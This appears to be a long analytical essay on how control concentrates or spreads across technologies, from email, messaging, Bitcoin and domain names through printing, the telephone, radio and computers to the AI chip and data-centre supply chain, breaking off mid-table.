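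The rules for exchanging email date from 1982 and originally gave servers no way to check who had sent a message. Spammers exploited this, and operators added one defence after another. The owner of a domain name can now publish a list of the machines that may send its mail, sign each message, and tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Some receiving servers reject the first attempt from any unknown sender and wait for a second, which cut spam by 37 per cent in tests described in APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023). Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that Simple*, count nearly 500 standards documents related to email and its security, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier.

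An operator who follows all these rules may still have her messages sent to junk folders, because large providers also apply their own filters. A town library that rejects mail from Gmail will get complaints from its own users, but if Gmail rejects the library's mail, the library loses contact with a large part of the public and has little recourse. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) explains that he gave up his own server because email had become an oligopoly.

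Many organisations have moved their email to a few large providers. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analysed the public records that show where domains receive their mail. Among the million most popular domains, 44.6 per cent of those that publish such a record ran their own mail server in 2016, compared with 22.4 per cent in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8 per cent and Microsoft for 16.8 per cent, while the next named provider has 1.9 per cent. Berezin's older data come from a different list of popular sites, which may account for some of the change. But Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, followed a stable set of domains from 2017 to 2021 and also found that a few providers were gaining share.

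Berezin's shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.08, below the level American officials consider moderately concentrated. The index is a poor guide here because a mail provider with a fifth of the market can refuse mail from anyone who writes to its customers, while a web host with the same share can refuse only its own customers. Berezin also counts domains rather than people, so gmail.com counts once, although UC San Diego's *Who's Got Your Mail?* cites an estimate of 1.5 billion Gmail users.

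A broader count of 30.3 million domains, in DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026), gives lower shares of 12.0 per cent for Google and 9.6 per cent for Microsoft. Some of the smaller providers' share probably represents mailboxes that nobody uses. Toorop points out in *Who is "really" running email?* that the French host OVH automatically sets up a mail record for every name a customer registers, even if the customer only wants a website.

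Large providers can also set rules for everyone else. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a policy on messages that fail the checks, and many more domains then published one. But the requirement did not lead most domains with a policy to enforce it fully; Berezin found that only 46.9 per cent do.

Federation still gives email users some protection. When Karim Khan lost his Microsoft account, he could write to the same people from Proton Mail, including those who used Microsoft's service. If he had lost his account on a closed messaging service, he would have had to persuade his contacts to join him on another. People who own their domain name can also keep their address when they change providers, though Gmail users cannot.

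### Chat and social networks

Chat could have developed as email did, because the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP) lets users of different chat services write to each other. Google's chat service supported this from 2006, but the replacement Google introduced in 2013 did not. WhatsApp built its system on a modified version of XMPP but did not connect it to other services. Nottingham uses XMPP to show the weakness of a voluntary standard, since a company can use the protocol without connecting to its competitors.

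Mastodon applies federation to social networking. Thousands of separately run servers exchange posts, and each sets its own rules. Fewer than a million people used Mastodon in a typical month of 2025, while Meta's Threads had about 400 million monthly users that August. Threads can exchange some posts with Mastodon, so one company's service is now far larger than the rest of the federation. Mastodon also has concentration within it, since its official app has steered newcomers to one large server since 2023 because having to choose among thousands put people off.

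Bluesky passed 40 million accounts in October 2025. Its design lets people store their posts on any compatible server and read them in any compatible app, but nearly all users rely on the Bluesky company's servers and most use its app. In April 2025 the company hid dozens of accounts from users in Turkey to comply with government orders. Other apps on the network did not apply the block, so people in Turkey who knew about them could still read those accounts, but the company's default determined what most users saw.

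### Bitcoin's miners and owners

In distributed consensus, many computers agree on a record without trusting one another. Bitcoin's blockchain is a list of payments grouped into blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by making enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power, so pretending to be a thousand miners does not improve its odds.

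Miners with most of the computing power could refuse other people's payments or reverse their own. They could not spend anyone else's coins, which would require the owners' secret keys. Suppose an attacker has a share q of the power and is secretly building an alternative record in which it never paid a seller. If its record is six blocks behind the public one, its chance of ever catching up is

(q/(1 − q))⁶

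The chance that an attacker six blocks behind the honest Bitcoin chain ever catches up depends on the attacker's share of the network's computing power. It is about two in a million for an attacker with 10 per cent of the power, 0.6 per cent for one with 30 per cent and 30 per cent for one with 45 per cent. An attacker with half or more is certain to catch up eventually. Bitcoin's security therefore depends on how widely mining is distributed, which the software does not control.

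In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2022) measured how Bitcoin mining capacity is distributed among miners. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner with 0.001 per cent of the total power, working alone, would find a block only about once every two years, so a pool gives it a much steadier income. Makarov and Schoar traced the largest pools' payments to individual miners. According to Fortune (2021), they found that the top 10 per cent of miners controlled 90 per cent of capacity and about 50 miners controlled half.

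Bitcoin mining pools are still concentrated. In 2025 the two largest, Foundry USA and AntPool, together produced roughly half of all blocks. A pool usually chooses which payments go into its blocks, but its members can leave quickly, as many did in 2014 when the pool GHash.io approached half of the total computing power. The owners of the machines therefore have more lasting control than the pools.

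In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining. Shortly before the ban, it had hosted about half of the world's mining capacity. The network's computing power fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad and others expanded. Payments continued throughout. A government with comparable authority over a bank messaging service could have shut the service down, so distributed consensus limited what one state could do.

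Ownership of bitcoin is also concentrated. Makarov and Schoar estimated that the 10,000 largest individual holders, about 0.014 per cent of the total, had 26 per cent of all bitcoin. By comparison, the richest 0.1 per cent of American households had about 16 per cent of the country's wealth. The bitcoin figure may be too low, since one person can hold coins at many addresses. By the end of 2025 a single company, Strategy, held more than 3 per cent of all the bitcoin that can ever exist. A large holder can move the price by selling, but owning bitcoin gives no vote on which payments enter the record. Owning coins does give influence on Ethereum, where participants pledge them for the right to add blocks.

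### ICANN and the register of names

Where a function needs a single register, designers can try to control the organisation that keeps it. ICANN, a non-profit based in California, decides which endings the domain name system includes and which organisation runs each one. Its contracts with the registries for endings such as .org let it set conditions on how they operate. ICANN's authority depends on the operators of the world's resolvers, who choose to use the root it oversees.

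In February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying that its role was to keep the internet working and that it had to remain neutral. On the same day, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Russian banks. ICANN's refusal suggests that a hub's governance can affect whether anyone uses it to exclude a country, but the comparison with SWIFT is limited because ICANN received a request rather than a legal order.

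The teacher with the council website has more reason to care about prices if her domain name ends in .org. In 2019 ICANN removed the limit on what the .org registry could charge, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Later that year the Internet Society, which owned the registry, agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, after non-profits protested and California's attorney general sent a critical letter. Users had a formal voice in both decisions, but the outcome matched their wishes only in the second, when a public official with authority over ICANN supported them.

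Several groups dispute ICANN's legitimacy. Russia and China have long argued that governments should oversee domain names through an international body such as the ITU. Others object that ICANN remains subject to American law even though the American government gave up its contract in 2016. Nottingham also warns that a body like ICANN may come under the control of the industries it governs. Some critics want a blockchain instead, but most browsers cannot open the names that blockchain systems already sell.

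### What encryption took away from networks

In these cases, some control returned through spam filters, default apps, mining pools or a governing body. Nottingham writes in the Internet Society's *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that centralization "has a habit of popping up elsewhere". Web encryption is good evidence against the stronger claim that control always moves to another layer, which, if true, would make decentralization pointless.

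On the early web, any network that carried a page could read and change it. The American telephone company Verizon, for example, added a tracking code to its mobile customers' web requests so that advertisers could recognise them even after they deleted their cookies. Encrypted connections, known as HTTPS, prevent this. In 2015 fewer than half of the pages opened in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, but by 2020 about 95 per cent did. Nottingham explains that a network can no longer insert itself into such a connection unless one end allows it, and otherwise learns only basic routing information.

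Encryption also made selective censorship harder. Wikipedia switched entirely to HTTPS in 2015, so network operators could no longer see which article someone was reading. When Turkey objected to a few articles in 2017, it had to block the whole encyclopedia, which was harder to defend than blocking only those articles. The block lasted almost three years, until the country's Constitutional Court ruled against it.

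Some of the power that access providers lost moved elsewhere. Certificate authorities and browser makers became more important, and a content delivery company such as Cloudflare usually decrypts the pages it delivers. But a site's owner can choose whether to use Cloudflare, whereas she could never choose her readers' networks. A certificate authority cannot read the pages it vouches for. Nobody took over the access provider's ability to read and rewrite nearly everything its customers opened, so total control fell.

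Encryption has protected email less well. At one time, someone along the route was removing the offer of encryption from 96 per cent of emails sent from Tunisia to Gmail, so they travelled in readable form. By 2023, APNIC reported, about 90 per cent of ordinary providers supported encryption between servers, but most would still send a message unencrypted if the encrypted connection failed. Even when it works, this encryption hides messages only from the networks in between, and the mail providers can still read them. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption hides the content from the company too, but Meta can still see who is writing to whom and close their accounts.

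### What the Digital Markets Act has opened

If companies do not adopt an open standard voluntarily, a law can require them to. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, known as "gatekeepers". Since March 2024 it has required WhatsApp to exchange messages, free of charge, with any rival service in the Union that asks and meets its security conditions. The requirement was extended to group chats in September 2025 and will cover calls from September 2027.

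Eighteen months after the duty began, BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, reported that no rival had connected. It noted that the duty did not cover messages to businesses, from which a new service might earn money, and that users had to find their contacts on other services by hand. Two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected that November. BirdyChat had a waiting list of about 50,000 people when it launched across Europe in 2026 (Brussels Signal, 2026). Now called Balsio, it is the only outside app that can join WhatsApp groups, according to *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (Stan, 2026). Two better-known rivals, Signal and Threema, had said in 2024 that they would not connect because they feared for their users' privacy.

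A WhatsApp user also has to turn the feature on before anyone on another app can write to her. If a tenth of a Balsio user's contacts have done so, she still needs WhatsApp to reach the other nine tenths. The duty therefore reduces WhatsApp's network effect much less than full interoperability would. Euroconsumers' *Reimagining interoperability* (2025) concluded that the duty had not changed the market as intended. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) was more positive about the Act as a whole, though the Commission was partly judging its own enforcement. The Commission decided it was too early to extend the duty to social networks, partly because a study had found limited demand.

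The Act has had clearer effects on iPhones, where Apple's App Store used to be the only source of ordinary apps. Several other stores now operate in the Union. The games company Epic reported that 65 per cent of the people who began installing its store gave up before finishing. This fell to 25 per cent after Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, under pressure from the European Commission. Until then, Apple's installation screens had deterred most of Epic's users, even though Apple had formally allowed other stores for more than a year. The Commission also counted 102 requests from other developers for access to features of the phone between May and December 2025. Apple had released solutions for 22 of them.

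A gatekeeper can also open one function while closing another. After the messaging duty took effect, Meta barred rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to readmit them free of charge during an investigation (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The Commission had to use ordinary competition law to do this. Meta said it would appeal.

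### What central provision does better

Central services can change much faster than federated ones. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished giving more than a billion people end-to-end encryption through app updates, without most of them having to do anything. Email users have been able to encrypt their messages since the early 1990s, but few do, because both people need compatible software and no one can update every mail program at once. The content of an ordinary WhatsApp message is therefore better protected than that of an ordinary email, even though email is more decentralized. But WhatsApp's users have to trust Meta not to weaken that protection in a later update.

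Large providers can also employ specialists, although this does not always make them more secure. APNIC reports that 68 per cent of large email providers did not check the digital signatures on domain name records, compared with 32 per cent of small ones. The large providers seem to have put reliable delivery ahead of strict security. Nottingham notes that pooling many people's traffic can also improve privacy by making individuals harder to distinguish. This works only if the company pooling the traffic cannot identify them itself.

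A central service is also easier for the public to supervise. The European Union could order WhatsApp to work with other messaging services because one company was responsible for it, but officials could not realistically negotiate with thousands of Mastodon operators. Harmful material is easier to remove from a central service as well. In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, adopted Mastodon's free software, and Mastodon's developers could not stop it. Many server operators refused to connect to Gab, which kept its posts from their users but left Gab itself running. Cloudflare's chief executive, by contrast, had been able to drop the Daily Stormer on his own.

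## Whether other technologies followed the internet's pattern

The internet gave people new abilities and made many of them dependent on a few hubs, so it is tempting to expect the same from any technology that spreads widely. The argument has four steps:

1. The internet produced both hubs and widespread individual capability.
2. It did so for general reasons, such as network effects, economies of scale and cheap copying.
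3. New technologies share those reasons.
4. New technologies will therefore produce both hubs and widespread capability.

There is good evidence that the internet both concentrated and distributed control, although far more people gained the ability to publish than gained an audience. The claim that it did so for general reasons is only half right. Network effects and economies of scale favour large suppliers in many industries, but much of what individuals gained came from particular decisions, such as building a network that would carry any application.

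France's state telephone company launched an online service called Minitel across the country in 1982 and gave away millions of terminals. Years before the web existed, people used them to book train tickets, check bank accounts and chat. But a business needed the company's approval to offer a service, and users could not install programs on the basic terminal.

Public money also mattered. The sociologist Paul Starr points out in The American Prospect (2011) that the U.S. Defense Department created the internet and paid for almost all the early development of electronics and computers after the Second World War. A technology without such a sponsor might have the internet's network effects without its openness. The claim that the same causes are shaping new technologies therefore needs checking case by case, and outcomes are known only for older technologies.

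### Printing

By 1500, about fifty years after Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, printers worked in more than 200 European towns. A prosperous craftsman could afford a press, and any printer could copy another's book. Martin Luther's 1517 criticisms of the Church spread across Germany within months because printers in several cities reproduced them without asking him.

A press is heavy and hard to hide, so governments found printers easier to control than readers. England confined nearly all printing to London and let the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, search workshops and seize illegal books. After Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, printers soon set up in provincial towns and started newspapers there. Presses were much the same as before, so the wider distribution of control came from the change in law.

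In the nineteenth century, by contrast, steam presses made each copy of a newspaper cheaper, so more people could afford to buy one. But the presses themselves cost far more, so fewer people could afford to start a newspaper. James Gordon Bennett started the *New York Herald* in 1835 with about $500, but by around 1850 a new mass-circulation daily in the city needed something like $100,000.

### The telephone and Wu's cycle

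Tim Wu, an American law professor, argues in *The Master Switch* (2010) that information industries swing between open and closed in a pattern he calls the Cycle. A new technology begins as a hobby that anyone can take up and ends "strictly controlled by a single corporation or cartel", until another invention opens the industry again. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said that after 10 or 15 years customers want something more reliable and a businessman wins them over with a better product, so closure seldom resembles an authoritarian takeover. The harm appears later, as when AT&T shelved an answering machine and magnetic recording tape that its engineer Clarence Hickman had invented in the 1930s. Executives feared that people would stop using the telephone if they could be recorded.

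The telephone is one of Wu's main examples. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, compares his account with the historical record. Bell, the company that became AT&T, concentrated on connecting financial centres. After its first patents expired in 1894, independent companies, some of them farmers' cooperatives, served the places it had neglected. By 1907 the independents had 3.1 million telephones and Bell had 3.0 million.

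The rival networks did not connect, so some offices kept two telephones. But the independents reported that 97 or 98 per cent of calls were local, so coverage of a caller's own region was worth more to her than a large national network. In Muncie, Indiana, Bell's customers could call New York and Boston, while its rival's customers could call towns ten and twenty miles away. Because the network effect was so local, different companies could have ended up leading in different regions.

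Wu blames the monopoly that followed on Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, who bought up competitors. Decherney and colleagues found that the independents still had 45 per cent of the country's telephones in 1913, when AT&T made a commitment to the government that sharply reduced its purchases. The purchases picked up again only in 1917. By then, many independents wanted to sell because few new customers remained. The federal government then ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918. The postmaster general, who regarded competing systems as wasteful, approved 34 mergers between them.

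Regulators treated AT&T as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms, so its monopoly did not let it choose its customers or their messages. Starr therefore denies that the monopoly reduced free expression. He compares it with the early American Post Office, another monopoly, which Congress required to carry newspapers at subsidised rates whatever their politics. AT&T had much more power over equipment. It objected even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and regulators supported AT&T until a court overruled them in 1956.

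The government broke up AT&T in 1984, which Wu counts as a return to openness. The break-up helped firms that wanted to sell long-distance calls, equipment and data services to people who used local lines. A household in 1985 could connect another firm's modem to its line, but it could still buy the line from only one company, because each of the seven new regional companies had a local monopoly. Decherney and colleagues conclude that Wu uses "open" for quite different things, and that his Cycle is one of many possible cycles.

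### Radio

Clubs, churches and schools owned some of the first American radio stations because starting one in the 1920s cost little. But nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to allocate frequencies. A federal commission began doing this in 1927 and favoured well-equipped commercial stations. National broadcasters also needed AT&T's long-distance lines, the only practical way to carry sound across the country. Small broadcasters therefore depended on a regulator to stay on the air and on a telephone company to reach listeners outside their area.

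Wu's main figure here is David Sarnoff, who ran the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and its subsidiary NBC. Decherney and colleagues reply that NBC always had serious competition. Its rival CBS used government pressure to make AT&T open its lines to other networks. In 1941, federal regulators adopted rules that forced RCA to give up one of its two networks, which became ABC. The correction is fair, but it would have made little difference to a would-be broadcaster, who still had only a few national networks to approach. Listeners gained news and music but could not use their sets to transmit.

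Wu also accuses Sarnoff of delaying FM radio, which has better sound than AM. Starr tests this by looking at Australia, where Sarnoff had no influence. FM broadcasts began there in 1947, stopped in 1961 for lack of an audience and started again in 1975. FM probably spread slowly in both countries because people already owned AM sets.

### Electricity and rooftop solar

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the American historian of technology Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the first kingdoms of the ancient Near East. He described authoritarian technics as large, centrally directed systems that are powerful but unstable, and democratic technics as small-scale methods, directed by a craftsman or farmer, that are weak but durable. He thought people accepted modern authoritarian systems because of a "magnificent bribe", in which everyone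 can have a share of the goods if they ask for nothing the system does not supply and take what it offers in the form provided.

The electricity grid fits only part of this description, and Mumford's bargain describes broadcast radio better. The company that owns the wires can disconnect a house, but it does not decide what the household plugs in. A small workshop with an electric motor could do work that had once needed a steam engine. The grid is therefore a central system that let people do more of what they chose, and it fits neither of Mumford's two categories well.

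The grid's benefits also depended on politics. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private companies expected to lose money on rural lines. Federal loans, mostly to cooperatives, helped connect nearly all the rest over the next two decades.

Rooftop solar panels let a household make its own power. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that are merely more compatible with one. He thought the atomic bomb required a strict chain of command. Supporters of solar energy, he wrote, made the weaker claim that it suited a decentralized society but did not guarantee one.

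A solar panel can work for 25 years or more without its manufacturer's help, so China's dominance of panel manufacturing gives it little power over panels already on roofs. But most home systems connected to the grid switch off during a power cut, to protect people repairing the lines, unless the owner has also bought a battery and the right switching equipment. Since 2020, South Australia has required new home systems to allow remote disconnection. The authorities first disconnected systems this way in March 2021, when solar output was high and demand was so low that they feared for the grid's stability. Companies can also put the same panels in large solar farms and sell the power as conventional power stations do.

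### From mainframes to personal computers

In 1964 Mumford grouped the inventors of computers with those of nuclear bombs and space rockets as the pyramid builders of the age. This was reasonable at a time when computers were room-sized mainframes, many of them made by IBM, that only governments, universities and large companies could afford. By 1977 Apple was selling a computer for the home.

The change came from the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one cheap chip. Intel sold its chips to anyone, so a small company could assemble a computer without designing the hardest part. MITS did this in 1975 with a kit called the Altair 8800. The basic kit could do very little, so MITS included slots for extra memory and other equipment. Competitors copied the slots, used the existing add-ons, and soon drove MITS out of the market. Microsoft, which had written a programming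 language for the Altair, outlasted them all. It treated its software as private property, and Bill Gates publicly rebuked hobbyists for copying it.

IBM repeated MITS's experience on a larger scale. It built its personal computer from parts that other manufacturers could buy, and those manufacturers made compatible machines that eventually pushed IBM out of the business. The machines all needed Microsoft's operating system, so control over personal computing moved from the maker of the machine to the maker of one layer of software, as it later moved between layers of the internet.

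Microsoft could charge nearly every computer manufacturer, but it could not easily stop people from using computers they had already bought. Ownership may have mattered more to users than open design. The Commodore 64, which Decherney and colleagues call the best-selling computer of all time, was not open, yet its more than 17 million buyers could write and run programs on it without the company's permission.

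### Satellite internet and cheap weapons

Starlink, an internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to thousands of satellites. A dish costs a few hundred dollars and works far from any cable. Iranians have smuggled dishes into the country to get online during government shutdowns, and Ukraine's army has depended on the service since 2022. The dishes are spread among many users, but every connection goes through SpaceX.

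In October 2026 Starlink slowed abruptly for Ukrainian forces. The limits affected drones and other fast-moving equipment for more than a week, and commanders reported losing drones, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026). President Zelenskyy said that his forces had failed to intercept some Russian attack drones as a result. It is still unclear who gave the order. Musk said the American government controlled the speeds, according to *Musk Says U.S. Government is in Control of Starlink Speeds* (Jewett, 2026). *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service* (Yildirim, 2026) describes one newspaper report that Musk gave the order and another that the White House did. Both deny giving it. Later that month Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's rules by using a civilian service for offensive strikes. Former officials told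 Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations had both asked SpaceX to turn the service on or off in various countries, including Yemen, Lebanon and Iran.

A well-known theory about weapons doesn't fully account for these events. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell argued that the most important question about the new weapon was how difficult it was to make. He wrote that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks and bombing planes therefore favoured strong states, while muskets and rifles had helped the American and French revolutions succeed. He allowed that there would be exceptions.

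Orwell's rule has a mixed record. Nuclear weapons are still expensive, and only nine countries have them. Orwell also expected the bomb to leave subject peoples with even less hope, but most European colonies became independent within thirty years. Some fought with cheap rifles, as his theory would suggest, but many won independence largely by negotiation.

Ukraine's drones resemble the rifle in how easily they can be made, since a small workshop can build one for a tiny fraction of the price of a bombing plane. But some of these drones need a connection that a foreign company or government can withdraw, whereas a rifle works wherever its owner carries it. Control of a weapon therefore depends on what it needs in order to work, as well as on how difficult it is to manufacture, which was Orwell's question.

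### Six features to check

Six features of a technology account for much of the difference between these cases.

- The cost of entry is what a new supplier must spend to start. Winner describes a tomato-harvesting machine that cost more than $50,000. As it spread, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.
- The cost of copying is what a user must spend to make another working example. A pamphlet or a program is cheap to copy and so hard to suppress, but nobody can copy a satellite network.
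- Continued supply is whatever the user needs from someone else after the purchase. A solar panel needs only sunlight, while a Starlink dish needs SpaceX every second.
- Interoperability decides whether a user can change supplier and still reach the same people or use the same equipment. Callers in Muncie would have gained a great deal from it, and makers of IBM-compatible computers did.
- Substitutes are the other ways of doing the same job. Starlink's rivals have far fewer satellites, which leaves Ukraine with few good alternatives.
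- Legal reach is a government's practical ability to make suppliers or users obey. England could inspect a few dozen printing workshops in London, but it could not have inspected every bookshelf.

Combining these features into a single score would be misleading, because they can have opposing effects on control and mostly affect different things. A high cost of entry limits the number of suppliers, and a need for continued supply gives those suppliers power over people who have already bought the product. The solar panel industry, for example, is concentrated but has little control over panel owners.

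The pattern of control also differs between layers of the same technology. In the 1980s, it was cheap to start making personal computers but very hard to replace the operating system they ran.

### Few cases and political choices

Six cases cannot establish a general rule. Six features, each high or low, can combine in 64 ways, so almost any theory about how they interact would fit six technologies. The cases are also not independent, since early radio networks and the early internet both used AT&T's lines. And people tend to remember the technologies that produced famous companies. Bicycles and cameras gave millions of people new abilities without giving anyone a way to cut them off, but they seldom appear in books about information empires. Starr complains that Wu considers only the United States in the twentieth century, and that some industries, such as book publishing, do not follow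 the Cycle.

The cases are more useful as counterexamples. A monopoly that had to carry everyone's messages shows that having a single supplier does not always lead to censorship, and the Commodore 64 shows that a computer with a closed design can still give its owners a great deal of freedom.

Law and politics pose a more serious problem for the argument from the internet. English printing spread because a law lapsed, the telephone companies merged with government encouragement, and American farms got electricity through public loans. If political choices produced these outcomes, a new technology's features are a poor guide to what will happen to it. Wu accepts that his Cycle is not inevitable. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’* (2025), he emphasised a recurring political cycle in which concentrated economic power eventually provokes a public reaction,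 as it did in the New Deal.

Technology affects how hard a political choice is to enforce. In Germany, ordering a few domestic radio stations to change their programmes was far easier than enforcing the 1939 ban on listening to foreign ones. Many Germans went on listening quietly at home, because the police could not monitor every household.

### Does AI reverse the internet's logic?

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, rejects the comparison between the internet and AI altogether. The early internet needed no permission, let different systems work together, allowed users to leave, and kept most of its intelligence in the machines at its edges. Komaitis argues that the most powerful AI systems have the opposite properties. They need enormous amounts of data and computing power, keep their intelligence at the centre, and make their users more dependent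 over time. If he is right, AI will produce hubs without giving individuals much capability. He puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero".

Komaitis's comparison is uneven because it sets the internet's early protocols against today's commercial AI services. An AI service is more like a search engine or a social network, which also keeps its most important systems in a company's data centres. Search and social media companies grew on top of open protocols, and people gained abilities from them anyway. Komaitis also accepts that some AI models run on a user's own computer and that people can modify them. He calls these models exceptions, but their number and quality could change, so he is much too confident in saying "effectively zero".

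The history of computers supports his worry in one respect. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap machines to replace mainframes. It argues that AI systems are instead getting bigger, because making them more intelligent takes more computing power, data and energy. The essay presents concentrated power as a possible default outcome, but not an inevitable one.

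Growth in the most capable AI models does not rule out a repeat of what happened to mainframes, though. The largest computers kept growing throughout the personal computer era, while machines as powerful as an old mainframe became small and cheap enough to put on a desk. Most people never needed the largest computer, but whether AI users will need the most capable model depends on the task. A cheap model that is two years behind may be good enough for drafting letters, but not for defending a network against an attacker who has the newest one.

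## Where control over AI is concentrated

Someone who needs the newest AI model, rather than one from two years ago, depends on a chain of suppliers. The chain runs from the companies that make chip-printing machines, through chip factories and data centres, to the few companies that train the models and sell access to them. One stage has a single supplier, and others have three or four.

### Chips and data centres

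ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, so this market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1. ASML depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss for the machines' mirrors. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to make only about 100 of the machines in 2030. He said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that money alone cannot quickly raise this number, because every company in the supply chain would also have to expand. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines and, under American pressure, has kept them out of China.

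TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips. In 2025 it earned about 70 per cent of world revenue from making chips for other companies. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but moving a chip to a different factory means redesigning much of it. The fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia's chips supply roughly 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the rest comes from chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. Large customers are trying to spread their purchases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI fight for compute*. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is enough for a large city.) Switching is harder when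 engineers have designed a model around one chip. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel says the Chinese company DeepSeek fitted parts of a model so closely to an Nvidia chip that the model runs poorly on Google's chips. A customer who leaves Nvidia for AMD or Google still depends on TSMC to make the chips.

Three companies control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so even the leading AI developers have only revocable access to what they need most. Some of these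 suppliers are also rivals, such as SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis.

Long contracts give developers some protection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a five-year lease under which Anthropic will use more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, for which investors lent $34.5 billion. But while chips are scarce, a developer that lost a gigawatt of chips in a dispute could not replace them in a few weeks.

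### Export controls and smuggling

The United States uses its position in the chip industry to restrict what China can buy. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. The rules also apply to foreign factories such as TSMC's, because they rely on American tools and software. The Commerce Department can also write directly to a company, as it did to Nvidia in 2025 about particular products, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The policy has changed often. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and that December it decided to let Nvidia sell China a fairly advanced chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

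Patel estimates that China was adding 30 to 35 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2022 and now adds less than 10 per cent of new AI capacity. He attributes part of the fall to American investors' greater willingness to fund start-ups, so export controls do not account for all of it.

Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Patel says, without giving quantities, that in 2026 China still relied heavily on smuggled chips and on chips that TSMC had made for customers it did not realise were acting for Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with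 a middle estimate of 140,000.

If those 140,000 chips were all Nvidia H100s, they would need about 200 megawatts, including cooling. Patel estimates that each of China's leading AI developers except ByteDance has 100 to 200 megawatts in total. One year's smuggling could have equipped a serious competitor while adding little to China's share of the world's capacity. So the controls restrict how much AI the whole country can run far more than they restrict any one favoured company. They have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which Patel expects to grow quickly from 2028.

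### Why training favours large companies

Patel says that the main stage of training Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At his price of $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, that would cost at most $500 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford once.

The research before a final training run costs much more than the run itself. Patel estimates that a leading developer uses about half its computing power for experiments, a tenth for producing the models it releases, and the rest for serving customers. Anthropic started 2026 with somewhat less than two gigawatts of computing capacity. Two gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, and half of that would go to experiments. A newcomer with $500 million could afford the final run but not the research needed to decide what to train.

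Once a model exists, its developer can spread these costs over all its users, as a search engine does. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that teaching a model a skill costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion do. He adds that when chips are scarce, the developer with the best model earns the most from each chip and can outbid the others for more. Developers can also use good models to help build the next ones.

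Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. A few companies decide where most of it goes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
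|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
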